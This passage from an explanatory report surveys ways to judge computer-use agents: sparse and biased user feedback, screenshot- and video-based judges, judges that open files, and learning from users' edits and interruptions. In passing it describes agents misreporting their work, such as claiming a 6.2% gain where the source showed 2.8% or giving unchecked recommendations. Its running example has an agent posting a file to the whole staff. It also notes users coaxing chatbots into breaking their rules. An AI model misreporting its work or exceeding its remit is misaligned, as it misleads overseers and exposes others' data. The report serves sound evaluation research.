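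In a larger test, three simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 73.6% with the best rival method. An agent using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 still did so in 68.8% of rounds. Task scores stayed about the same. Real users' corrections may be harder to interpret than simulated users' corrections, and a misread correction could spoil later work.

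### Who answers, and what they see

All of these methods depend on people giving feedback, and few do. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. One-click ratings are also sparse.

People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an agent, but only 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. The developer receives 16 good ratings and 20 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 44% instead of 80%. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not fix this.

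Experience with AI also affects who gives feedback. The inexperienced chatbot users Sharma and colleagues interviewed often didn't know they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Recruitment can add to the imbalance. Wang and colleagues required their paid voters to have used AI models before, and the FeedbackGPT participants came from technology companies and universities.

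People who do answer can judge only what they see and notice. Voters in *Computer Agent Arena* watched recordings of the screen. One agent, CoAct-1, could also run code in the background, and some of its errors never appeared in the recordings. A voter might see that the result was wrong without knowing why, and could miss a harmful change that left the visible result intact. *Computer Agent Arena* also removed tasks that needed internet accounts or payments, so the votes provide little evidence about mistakes like the staff-wide post.

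People may not look closely at the evidence, even when it is on the screen. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows mathematically that, when people's attention is low, the information in each comparison grows with the square of their attention. Halving their attention would leave a quarter of the information, so a developer would need four times as many comparisons to learn the same amount.

The material reviewers receive also limits what they can report. Zhu and colleagues gave their annotators a text version of each attempt, without screenshots. The resulting measures for web tasks did not include mistakes in reading the screen, to which *WebVoyager* had attributed a quarter of its agent's failures.

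## Judging from screenshots and recordings

A judge that can see the screen has a better chance of catching such mistakes. But one attempt may produce more than a hundred screenshots, most of them nearly identical, and any of them could be the one that shows the mistake. A developer has to choose what to record, which images to give the judge, and whether to present them as images or in another form, such as text.

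### The final screen or every step

Judging only the final screen takes the least compute. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) tested this on 1,260 tasks, such as turning on dark mode, in 42 applications that come with macOS. A model received the instruction and the last screenshot, then answered "done" or "not done" and gave a reason. The five models tested, which are now old, matched human verdicts in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the agent it judged.

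Even these verdicts helped the agents. When the judge answered "not done", the agent read the reason and continued from where it had stopped. One retry raised success rates by an average of 27% (relative), although part of that gain may come from having a second try.

The final screen is enough to judge whether an agent turned on dark mode, because the result stays in view. It is less useful when the agent closes a window, moves to another page or makes a mistake halfway through. The judge then needs a record of the whole attempt, either a screenshot after each action or a continuous recording. A recording also captures brief events, such as an error message that disappears after two seconds.

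*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, judged attempts from different kinds of record. These results are for recordings of people using Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Roughly half of the recordings matched their instructions.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final screenshot and a short list of actions | 55.0% |
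| First and last screenshots and a detailed list of actions | 58.5% |
| Every step, 360 pixels high | 48.5% to 50.0% |
| Up to 100 steps, 720 pixels high | 69.0% |
| Up to 100 steps, 720 pixels high, after training as a judge | 84.0% |

More images helped only when they were sharp enough. At 360 pixels, small text and buttons are hard to read, and the model did no better than chance. The methods used different prompts, so differences of a few points between them mean little. Song and colleagues' similar comparison for macOS and Windows is less reliable, because the published error rates imply that about three-quarters of the attempts given to the older methods were successes, compared with half of those given to the trained model.

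### Choosing screenshots for each criterion

An important screenshot can be overlooked if a judge receives every screenshot, or left out if it receives only the last few. The WebVoyager judge uses the most recent screenshots, up to a limit that is normally 30. WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?*, rates how relevant each screenshot is to the task and keeps the highest-rated ones. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier chooses screenshots separately for each criterion in the rubric.

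To do this, it fills in a grid. A model looks at one screenshot at a time and scores its relevance to every criterion. An invented grid for five screenshots from the receipts attempt might look like this, with scores from 0 to 10:

| Screenshot | Find the March receipts | Total them by department | Send only to the finance manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: folder of receipts | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 15: finished totals | 1 | 10 | 1 |
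| 22: file posted in the staff channel | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 27: email to the finance manager | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 30: spreadsheet on the screen | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose the judge can look at only two images at a time. The two with the highest overall scores are 15 and 27, which show correct totals and a correct email. The last two, 27 and 30, look equally good. With two images chosen for each criterion, the judge looks at 22 and 27 when it checks who received the file, so it sees the post to the whole staff.

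When two screenshots have the same score, the Universal Verifier keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. Once it has found highly relevant screenshots for a criterion, it also drops earlier ones with low scores. For an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the process took about 65 model calls. Most of these calls filled in the grid, which a smaller model can do for all the screenshots at once.

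The grid can still fail if the model filling it in misreads a screenshot. If the model mistook the staff channel for a private chat and gave screenshot 22 a low score, the judge might never examine that image closely. The separate search for side effects gives the judge another chance to notice it.

It is also hard to say how much the grid helps. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of their judge's advantage to how it handles screenshots, because WebVoyager and WebJudge still did worse when given the same underlying model. But neither of those judges uses a rubric, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the grid from the effect of the rubric.

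### Checking the agent's claims against the images

The Universal Verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone, then with the selected screenshots. A model that sees everything at once may use a fact from a screenshot to fill a gap in the agent's account and fail to detect that the agent had no basis for its claim. Differences between the two sets of scores show which claims need a closer look.

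When a claim and a screenshot conflict, the judge relies on the screenshot. In one task, an agent had to research an image-captioning model and report how it compared with others. The agent opened the right paper and reported an improvement of 6.2% on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. The paper's abstract, visible in a screenshot, gave 2.8%. A judge reading only the log would have seen that the agent visited the right page and gave a precise answer.

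### Turning screenshots into text

Another approach is to describe every screenshot in text before judging anything. *EVIDENT* does this in a benchmark of 220 web tasks in English and Korean. For each task, people listed what an agent would have to see on the website before it could give a reliable answer. The judge then works in three steps:

1. **Record what is visible.** A model writes down the text in each screenshot, along with visual details such as icons, badges and the contents of photographs. At this stage it does not decide whether the agent succeeded.
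2. **Link claims to evidence.** The judge splits the agent's answer into claims and looks for recorded evidence for each one. It does the same for the items on the human list.
3. **Decide what the evidence supports.** The judge checks these links again, using only the recorded evidence and not its own general knowledge.

In one task, a user with a background in finance and no technical training wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from Coursera, a website for online courses. The agent waited on the home page, opened nothing, and recommended a Google certificate, describing its contents in detail. The home page showed that the certificate existed, but not that it suited beginners. The recommendation was reasonable, but the agent had not checked it.

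An agent using Google's Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks, but the screenshots fully supported its answers in only 48.6%. The other answers may still have been correct, because a correct answer given from memory also counts as unsupported.

To test the method, the researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on 126 attempts. They used the same judge model throughout and changed only its input.

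| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from every screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All the screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Agreement was 89% to 97% when the judge worked from extracted text and 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the images. The judge had to choose among four labels: failure, a fully supported answer and two kinds of unsupported answer. That is harder than choosing between pass and fail, so these figures can't be compared with the accuracy figures for other judges.

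*EVIDENT* attributes this to a trade-off between detail and context when a judge works directly from images. To see all the screenshots at once, the judge has to shrink them and loses fine details, whereas viewing eight at a time keeps them sharp but makes it lose track of what happened earlier. With extraction, a model reads each screenshot separately, and the resulting text is short enough for the judge to consider the whole attempt at once.

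The drawback is that later steps can use only the details recorded in the first step. One agent recommended a piece of furniture and described its round top and slim legs, which were clearly visible in the product photo. The extracted text left out both details, so all three judge models tested wrongly rejected the answer. In another task, an agent claimed that photos of a recreation area showed a child playing in the sand. Two of the judges had no record of the photos and decided that the agent had never seen the evidence. The third accepted the claim, although the human annotators did not think the photos supported it.

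The main judge agreed with people on 95% of tasks about matching a user's words to a website's labels, but on only 86% of tasks that depended on visual details.

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for phone agents but also keeps the last screenshot as an image. For each step, a model takes the screen, the action and the user's instruction, notes the relevant details and predicts what the action will do. The judge then gets all these notes and the last screenshot.

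On a set of 116 attempts at phone tasks, this method was 93.0% accurate, compared with 74.6% for one that judged the whole attempt in a single pass. But a judge that saw only the final screen reached 91.2%, or about two fewer correct judgments. Extraction may therefore add little when the final screen already shows the result. Predicting an action's effect before seeing the next screen is also risky, because if a click on "Save" does nothing, the notes may still suggest that it worked.

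The methods also differ in what information the model is given when it describes an image. In *EVIDENT*, the model describes each screen without comparing it with the agent's answer. The Universal Verifier examines a screenshot against a particular criterion, so it would probably look at the table legs if a criterion mentioned them. But a model told what to look for may also be more likely to report finding it. One compromise is to extract text from every step and keep the original images, so the judge can return to them when a question depends on appearance.

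### Training a judge on recordings

Song and colleagues kept the images and trained a model, ExeVRM, to judge them. ExeVRM receives only the instruction and a video of the attempt, so it can judge any agent regardless of how that agent records its actions. The video is a series of screenshots, one per action, so it omits anything that appears and disappears between actions.

ExeVRM's training set has about 53,000 examples. About 30,000 come from two collections of computer work, AgentNet and ScaleCUA, and 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's own scripts labelled those attempts, so ExeVRM may have learned some of the errors that Epoch AI found in those scripts.

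The two collections contained mostly successful work, but a judge needs examples of failure too. To create them, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and asked it to write a new instruction that was plausible for the same screens but did not match what happened. For example, a recording of someone totalling receipts by department could serve as an example of failure if the new instruction asked for totals by employee. GPT-5.2 also explained the mismatch and marked the first step where it became clear. People then checked the examples and removed poor ones.

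This teaches the judge to compare the instruction with the recording. In real failures, though, the agent usually works on the right task and goes wrong along the way, as in the receipts attempt.

Long recordings at high resolution take up too much memory, so ExeVRM discards parts that are unlikely to matter. It divides each screenshot into small patches and applies two filters:

- **Plain areas:** The first filter joins neighbouring patches that look alike and discards any group of more than 40, such as a large blank background.
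- **Unchanged areas:** The second compares each patch with the last one it kept from the same position, and discards the new patch if the two are almost identical. Because it compares with the last patch kept, and not simply the previous screenshot, a series of tiny changes can eventually add up to something it keeps.

The judge sees only patches that pass both filters. In tests on a smaller version of ExeVRM, discarding only unchanged areas gave 80.3% accuracy and discarding only plain areas gave 77.6%. Using both filters gave 80.1%, but with 50 screenshots it needed about 27% less memory than the filter for unchanged areas alone. The lower memory use made it practical to train on sharper images. For the larger version, increasing the resolution from 360 to 720 pixels raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%.

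ExeVRM scored 84.7% on 789 recordings held back from training. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, scored 80.3%. ExeVRM did better overall because it rejected only 12% of successful attempts, while Seed-2.0 Pro rejected 25%. But the reported figures imply that ExeVRM also accepted more failed attempts, about 18% compared with 14% for Seed-2.0 Pro. A developer choosing training examples might therefore prefer Seed-2.0 Pro, since including a bad example does more harm than leaving out a good one.

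ExeVRM also lost its lead on real attempts by agents, scoring 82.5% to Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. It did best on the other recordings, where the failures came from mismatched instructions like those in its training data. The agent attempts covered only ten tasks, so they are weak evidence about agents in general, but they are still a reason to test a trained judge on real failures before relying on it.

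### What the screen leaves out

Even a judge that read every screenshot perfectly could not answer some questions about the agent's work. In the receipts spreadsheet, a cell showing 4,210 could contain a formula that adds up the receipts or a number that the agent typed in. The two look the same unless someone selects the cell. If the finance manager later corrects a receipt, only the formula will update the total.

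A spreadsheet that looks right on the screen may also be unsaved or saved in the wrong folder. It may contain hidden sheets that the recipient can open.

Recipients are even harder to identify. An email addressed to "Finance" might go to one manager or to a list of 40 people, and a channel's name doesn't show who belongs to it. A judge has to look up the members to find out.

### Letting the judge open the files

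*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can gather their own evidence. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 attempts, covering web research, files, databases and office documents. For the computer tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the machine. The judge could then read files, query the database or click around in the application before giving its verdict.

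They compared the same models with and without this access, using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of passed attempts that deserved to pass, with recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge passed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Access raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average F1 score from 64.5 to 77.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 mini's from 59.0 to 72.4. A stronger model could partly make up for a lack of access, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone.

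Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement came from accepting more good work. It caught few additional failures in some kinds of task, an important weakness that the average doesn't show.

| Type of work | Failures passed, record only | Failures passed, with access | Successes rejected, record only | Successes rejected, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
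| Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Even with full access to the files, the judge passed about half of the failed attempts at file tasks. GPT-5 mini did better on spreadsheets, where file access cut the share of failed attempts it passed from 37% to 9%. The figures for office work are rough because there were only 24 attempts at text documents, 38 at spreadsheets and 42 at slides.

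The judges usually opened something relevant but misunderstood it or drew the wrong conclusion. In one task, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and noticed the copies left behind. It considered the correct reading of the instruction but passed the attempt because it found the agent's interpretation "defensible". In a coding task, a judge read the whole file but never checked the line with the bug.

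DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on every type of task tested when it could take more actions to investigate before deciding. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 72.4 with low reasoning effort to 76.0 with medium, then fell to 73.8 with high.

The best evidence also varied by type of file. Judges could use screenshots, the accessibility tree (a text list of the items on the screen and their positions) or both. Screenshots alone worked best for text documents, while having both helped with spreadsheets. For slides, adding screenshots to the accessibility tree made little difference.

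Live checks need care outside a test environment. Replaying the receipts attempt on the company's real accounts would post the file to the whole staff again. A judge that clicks in a document could also change the work it is checking. It is safer to give the judge a copy of the finished state and read-only access to things like sent mail and channel membership.

### Work that has to look good

In one *AJ-Bench* task, an agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The judge found that the image's left edge had moved from position 364 to 930, past the slide's centre at about 834. It passed the attempt without having to decide whether the slide looked better.

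These tests provide little evidence of how well models judge design, which is often what matters for web pages and presentations. *AJ-Bench* left out office tasks with subjective requirements. The visual tasks in *EVIDENT* mostly concern facts, such as whether an eBay listing for trainers carries an authenticity badge, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to tell a well-designed page from a cluttered one.

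The shortcuts that help with long attempts could make design harder to judge. ExeVRM discards large plain areas, but empty space is part of a layout. Extracted text can record that a heading is blue and at the top of the page, but it doesn't convey well that the page feels crowded. Shrinking an image can hide uneven spacing or a slightly blurred logo.

A judge rarely needs to see the whole attempt to assess a design, so it can use its limited memory for full-size images of the finished work. For a presentation, it needs every slide as the audience will see it. For a web page, it needs several images, because a layout that works on a wide monitor may break on a phone, and some faults appear only when a menu is open.

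Some questions about appearance also have definite answers. A script can check whether text runs outside its box, whether two elements overlap, and whether the text contrasts enough with the background. A model can check whether a chart's labels match its data or whether the company's logo is current.

Whether a page draws attention to the right thing, or suits the company it represents, is more a matter of taste. Wu and colleagues' designers disagreed with one another, which suggests there may be no single correct judgment for a model to match. A developer will probably learn more about these qualities from a few designers marking up the page than from a model's score out of ten.

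## Inferring quality from what users do

Few users who ask an agent for a web page will annotate it for the developer, but all of them will publish it, change it, ask for another or close the window. These actions take users no extra effort. A product can record them for every task if its users have agreed, but it is hard to work out what each one means.

### What each action could mean

| Action | Innocent reading | Damning reading |
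|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | The work is right | The user didn't check it |
| Keep it | The work is still useful | Nobody has opened the file since |
| Edit it | The user prefers another wording or order | The agent made a mistake |
| Undo it | The user changed their mind | The agent did something unwanted |
| Repeat the instruction | The user wants the same thing for another file | The first attempt failed |
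| Rephrase the instruction | The user thought of a better question | The agent misunderstood |
| Interrupt the agent | The user already has what they need | The agent is going wrong |
| Take over | The user wants to do a delicate step personally | The agent is stuck |
| Abandon the task | The user got the answer and left | The user gave up |

What the user does next often shows which interpretation is right. Suppose the office worker repeats the receipts instruction with a change. If they change "March" to "April", the first spreadsheet was probably fine, but if they add "by department, not by employee", it probably wasn't. Software that only checks whether two instructions look alike would treat both repeats as complaints.

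The timing of an edit also helps show whether the agent made a mistake. If the finance manager changes a total a minute after opening the spreadsheet, the agent probably got it wrong, but a change three weeks later may mean that a late receipt arrived.

### Interruptions and takeovers

An interruption looks like a clear sign of trouble, but often it isn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A Claude model sorted them by cause, and these were the most common:

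| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three causes account for 19% of interruptions and don't imply bad work. Even the largest group includes both the agent's mistakes and facts the user had forgotten to mention.

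Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic suggests that new users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less need to step in later, while experienced users more often let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore make the agent appear to work worse for experienced users.

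In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop, or to operate menus and other page elements it couldn't handle. Some took control to prevent a mistake they couldn't have reversed. Others realised what they wanted only while watching. Someone who asks for toothpaste, for example, may not think to name a brand until the agent picks the wrong one.

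The participants fell into four groups according to how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back. One group stepped in often and alternated with the agent. Another made short corrections and then let the agent continue. A third rarely stepped in, but tended to finish the task themselves when they did. The fourth never stepped in, so the fact that they didn't is almost no evidence of how any particular task went. Comparing a person's behaviour with their own habits makes more sense than comparing it with an average across all users.

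Users can also stop an agent for different reasons. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), some people ended the agent's work because they expected it to fail whatever they did, and others because they did not know how to intervene. The second reason suggests a problem with the controls. People also interrupted the agent when they thought of a new task while watching.

Models are poor at predicting when a user will step in. Guo and colleagues gave models the history of each attempt, the current screen and the agent's next action. The best model they trained was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting that the user will do nothing. Its F1 score for interventions was about 30 out of 100, slightly better than the best untrained model's 29. These scores are rough because the test contained fewer than 40 interventions. If interventions really are this hard to predict,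 part of the reason is probably that they depend on the user as well as on the screen and the agent's action.

### Counting signs of dissatisfaction

Chat logs give a sense of how common each signal is. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, studied a Chinese AI assistant whose users had opted in to sharing their conversations. In 40,000 sampled sessions, they counted six signs of dissatisfaction:

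| Sign | Number found |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Skimming the reply | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Repeats and rephrasings outnumbered dislikes by more than 230 to 1, so a developer who looks only at dislikes will have very little evidence that users were unhappy. The ratio is not a count of unhappy users, though, because some repeats don't reflect dissatisfaction and one frustrated person can repeat a request several times.

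Fixed rules found the signs other than dislikes, and a language model then checked the matches. A message counted as a repeat or rephrasing if its wording closely resembled the previous request, and as a complaint or dismissal if it contained certain phrases. The rule for skimming uses the time between the reply and the user's next message. Both of these conditions must hold:

seconds until the next message ÷ characters in the reply < 0.15

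seconds until the next message < 30

A user counts as skimming a 100-character reply if they write again within 15 seconds. For replies longer than 200 characters, the limit is 30 seconds. Hong and colleagues chose these limits by looking at how quickly people had moved on just before they clicked "dislike". The limits suit Chinese, in which a character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so a developer would need to set new ones for other languages.

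Reading speed is a weak clue to quality, because someone who writes back quickly may have found the answer in the first line. It is even weaker for computer work, where a user might check one total in a long spreadsheet and correctly decide that the spreadsheet is fine. Sharing is also ambiguous, since people share both replies they like and replies they want to complain about.

### Predicting how users felt

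If behaviour is hard to interpret, a developer might ask a model to read the conversation and estimate whether the user was satisfied. *UXBench* tests this with 2,000 replies, split evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied users according to recorded feedback. All 26 general-purpose models were biased towards predicting satisfaction. The table shows the two best of them, the most biased one, and a judge the researchers trained.

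| Model | Overall accuracy | Satisfied cases recognised | Dissatisfied cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained judge | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Even Claude Opus 4.7 misclassified 38.5% of the dissatisfied users as satisfied. That false positive rate is high for a judge used to measure satisfaction or select training examples.

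The reasons for dissatisfaction may explain part of the bias. A model that labelled the 1,000 bad cases attributed 34.3% to replies that were too long or repetitive, 24.8% to incomplete work and only 11.0% to factual errors. A judge that looks mainly for errors will pass a correct reply that puts five paragraphs before the answer. An office worker may be similarly dissatisfied with a correct spreadsheet that has three extra sheets of explanation.

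When Hong and colleagues told five judge models to infer the user's knowledge, goal, mood and expectations before giving a verdict, accuracy rose by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or showing examples gave no consistent improvement.

The trained judge learned from about 17,000 replies that users had explicitly liked or disliked. It identified more of the dissatisfied users than any of the general models, but it also misclassified more of the satisfied users than most of those models did.

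Three people with customer service experience also tried the task, on 50 cases each. They matched the recorded feedback in 66% to 74% of cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that users' reactions depend partly on things outside the conversation.

### Does the feedback improve the work?

Feedback showing that users were unhappy may not help a developer much. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 108 conversations by hand from two public collections of chatbot conversations and found feedback almost everywhere in the later stages. In WildChat, a collection of everyday requests, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback on the previous reply, nearly all of it negative.

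Finding feedback automatically was much harder. With the best prompt tested, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. About 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In LMSYS, a collection of conversations that people mostly held to test models, users often got a chatbot to break its own rules and then praised it to encourage it to continue. Training a model to imitate praised replies would therefore teach it to break its rules more often.

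Liu and colleagues then used the complaints for training. A stronger model rewrote the replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and they trained smaller models on the rewrites. One of these, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions when trained on rewrites that used WildChat complaints, and 6.38 when trained on rewrites from scratch. On a benchmark of longer and harder requests, training with the complaints gave the lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0. They suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

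Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback does help and that model judges fail to detect this. They took 500 good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model plant four kinds of error, one at a time. For example, it might change an instruction to install a program only for administrators so that it says to install it only for everyone else. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated feedback about the error.

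Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. But when a stronger Gemini model compared the two versions without knowing about the error, it preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback only 27.2% of the time. The rest were ties. In the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it did so 34% of the time. (That last figure is shaky, because the model that decided which real complaints had been resolved agreed only weakly with human checkers.)

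Both benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used relied on model judges, so they may have understated the value of the complaints. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on feedback. They showed that feedback helps a model repair its current answer, which is easier than learning to give better answers in future.

Their experiment also shows how much the detail matters. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fixed errors at these rates:

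| What the model learned from the feedback | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% |
| That there was a problem | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% |

When a user undoes the agent's work or repeats the instruction, the developer learns at most that there was a problem. A user who interrupts with a comment may say what the problem was. Of these actions, only an edit contains the fix, which makes edits especially attractive as training data.

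### Learning from what developers leave behind

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe a system that learns from edits at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. It improves a tool that suggests code while a developer types. Each request gives the model the text before and after the cursor, and the model proposes what should go between them. Echo works out what it should have proposed by watching what happens to that gap:

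1. **Fix the surroundings.** Echo saves the text on both sides of the cursor at the moment of the request. These two blocks mark the gap.
2. **Wait for the developer to leave.** While both blocks remain in the file and the cursor stays between them, the developer is still working there. The wait ends when the developer edits another file, or changes or deletes either block.
3. **Take what remains.** Echo treats the text now in the gap as the right answer. The developer may have typed it, accepted it from the tool or mixed the two.
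4. **Trim it.** The developer may have written far more than one suggestion should contain, so a language model cuts the text down to the next logical piece, such as a single line.
5. **Filter it.** A model removes examples with broken code, passwords or personal data. It also checks the examples in which the right answer is to suggest nothing, for instance because the developer was only deleting text.
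6. **Balance the examples.** The researchers include about one "suggest nothing" example for every ten others, and reduce the number of trivial completions, very long ones and unusual pasted blocks. Then they train the model to produce each answer from the text around the gap.

Suppose a developer is writing a program to total the March receipts. The cursor is between a line that loads the receipts and one that returns the total. The tool suggests a line that adds up all the receipts. The developer accepts it, changes it to include only March, adds two lines that save a record of the result, and opens another file. Echo takes all three lines and keeps only the first. The model learns to suggest the March total instead.

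More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each. The researchers prepared a training set of 50,000 examples from this usage. Over five months of improvements to the process, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's own staff.

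The share of all code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, possibly because the model learned to make shorter suggestions and to make no suggestion when it was unlikely to help. Both the trimming and the "suggest nothing" examples encourage this. Developers may well prefer such a tool, but acceptance can rise because a tool attempts less, and neither figure measures bugs in the accepted code. The internal figures also compare different months, so changes in the users or their projects may have contributed.

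### Is the user's final version correct?

Echo's central assumption is that developers are responsible for their code and will therefore leave a correct version behind. This is reasonable for programs, because code that doesn't run causes trouble for whoever wrote it. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final version may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack to get something working.

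The rule for when to stop waiting is another weakness. If a developer opens another file to look up a name and changes something there, the wait ends, even if the first line is only half written. The filters can catch obviously broken code, but not a line that runs and does the wrong thing. If a test exposes the mistake an hour later, Echo may already have recorded it as the right answer.

The tool's own mistakes can also become training data. If a developer accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing, the fault stays in the gap, and Echo treats it as correct. The model then learns to make the same mistake with more confidence.

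Evidence from office work suggests more caution about relying on people's versions. In Wu, Zhao and colleagues' *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model writes notes on Airbnb's customer support cases, and staff can edit the notes. Reviewers compared the model's notes with notes that staff had written themselves. In English, the staff's notes scored 0.68 for completeness and 0.80 for truthfulness, while the model's scored 0.88 and 0.92. This shows that a busy person's version can be a poor standard for judging the model's. It doesn't show that staff made the model's work worse, because the notes they wrote were not edits.

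Airbnb therefore checks the edits before training on them. A model assesses every edited note, and people review a sample. If an edited note falls short, a stronger model rewrites it. The company then keeps only the pairs in which the new version is clearly better than the original. Training on about 8,000 such pairs, after the model had already learned from 30,000 other examples, raised its completeness score modestly, from 0.824 to 0.842, and left truthfulness almost unchanged.

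When an agent works across several programs, checking the final version of one file may also miss problems elsewhere. A system that monitored only the receipts spreadsheet would detect no edits and record a success, even while the office worker was deleting the post from the staff channel.

### Why edits are a skewed sample of mistakes

Users are more likely to correct a mistake if the fix takes seconds than if it takes an hour. Suppose an agent puts the wrong currency symbol in 100 spreadsheets and builds another 100 with a structure that is hard to update. If users correct 90 of the symbols but rebuild only 10 of the badly structured spreadsheets, wrong symbols will seem nine times as common as bad structure. A developer who trains on these edits will get an agent that uses the right currency symbols but still builds spreadsheets that are hard to update.

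Accepting can also become a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and 1,053 paid testers stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

Other edits express a preference rather than correct a mistake. The finance manager moves the departments into the accounting system's order, but another manager might move them back. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints to chatbots, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were more like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Such feedback is useful for serving that person in future, but it would mislead a model that serves everybody.

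One way to separate taste from error is to check whether different people make the same change. If 30 managers who have never met all change a formula in the same way, the formula was probably wrong. If half of them sort the departments one way and half the other, the agent should ask for each manager's preference or remember it. This test fails when everyone shares a bad habit, so important corrections still need a check against the facts.

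The most serious gap is mistakes that nobody notices, because users' silence about them looks the same as satisfaction. Users have little reason to inspect a polished spreadsheet, so an agent that learns to produce polished work could receive fewer corrections while making just as many errors.

*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which work to send to an expensive reviewer, either a person or a stronger model. The method estimates how likely the reviewer is to change each piece of work, then sends the pieces most likely to be changed, within a fixed budget. This finds more corrections for the money, but in live use developers can't tell how many mistakes remain in the work that isn't reviewed.

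Reviewing a random sample of the work that users leave untouched can show how often it contains mistakes. Suppose users leave 10,000 spreadsheets untouched. A reviewer checks 200 of them at random and finds mistakes in 10. That suggests about 500 of the 10,000 are faulty, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be anywhere from 250 to 900. The reviewer needs to see more than the user did, including the sent messages and the channels that the agent could post in.

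## Getting permission to record people's work

A reviewer who searches sent messages and staff channels for an agent's mistakes will also read things that other people wrote. Screen recordings can also capture other people's information. A recording of the receipts task might include an employee's card number on a scanned receipt, a private message that pops up, and colleagues' conversations in the staff channel. The office worker can agree to be recorded, but can't agree on behalf of the other people whose information appears.

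### What a recording picks up

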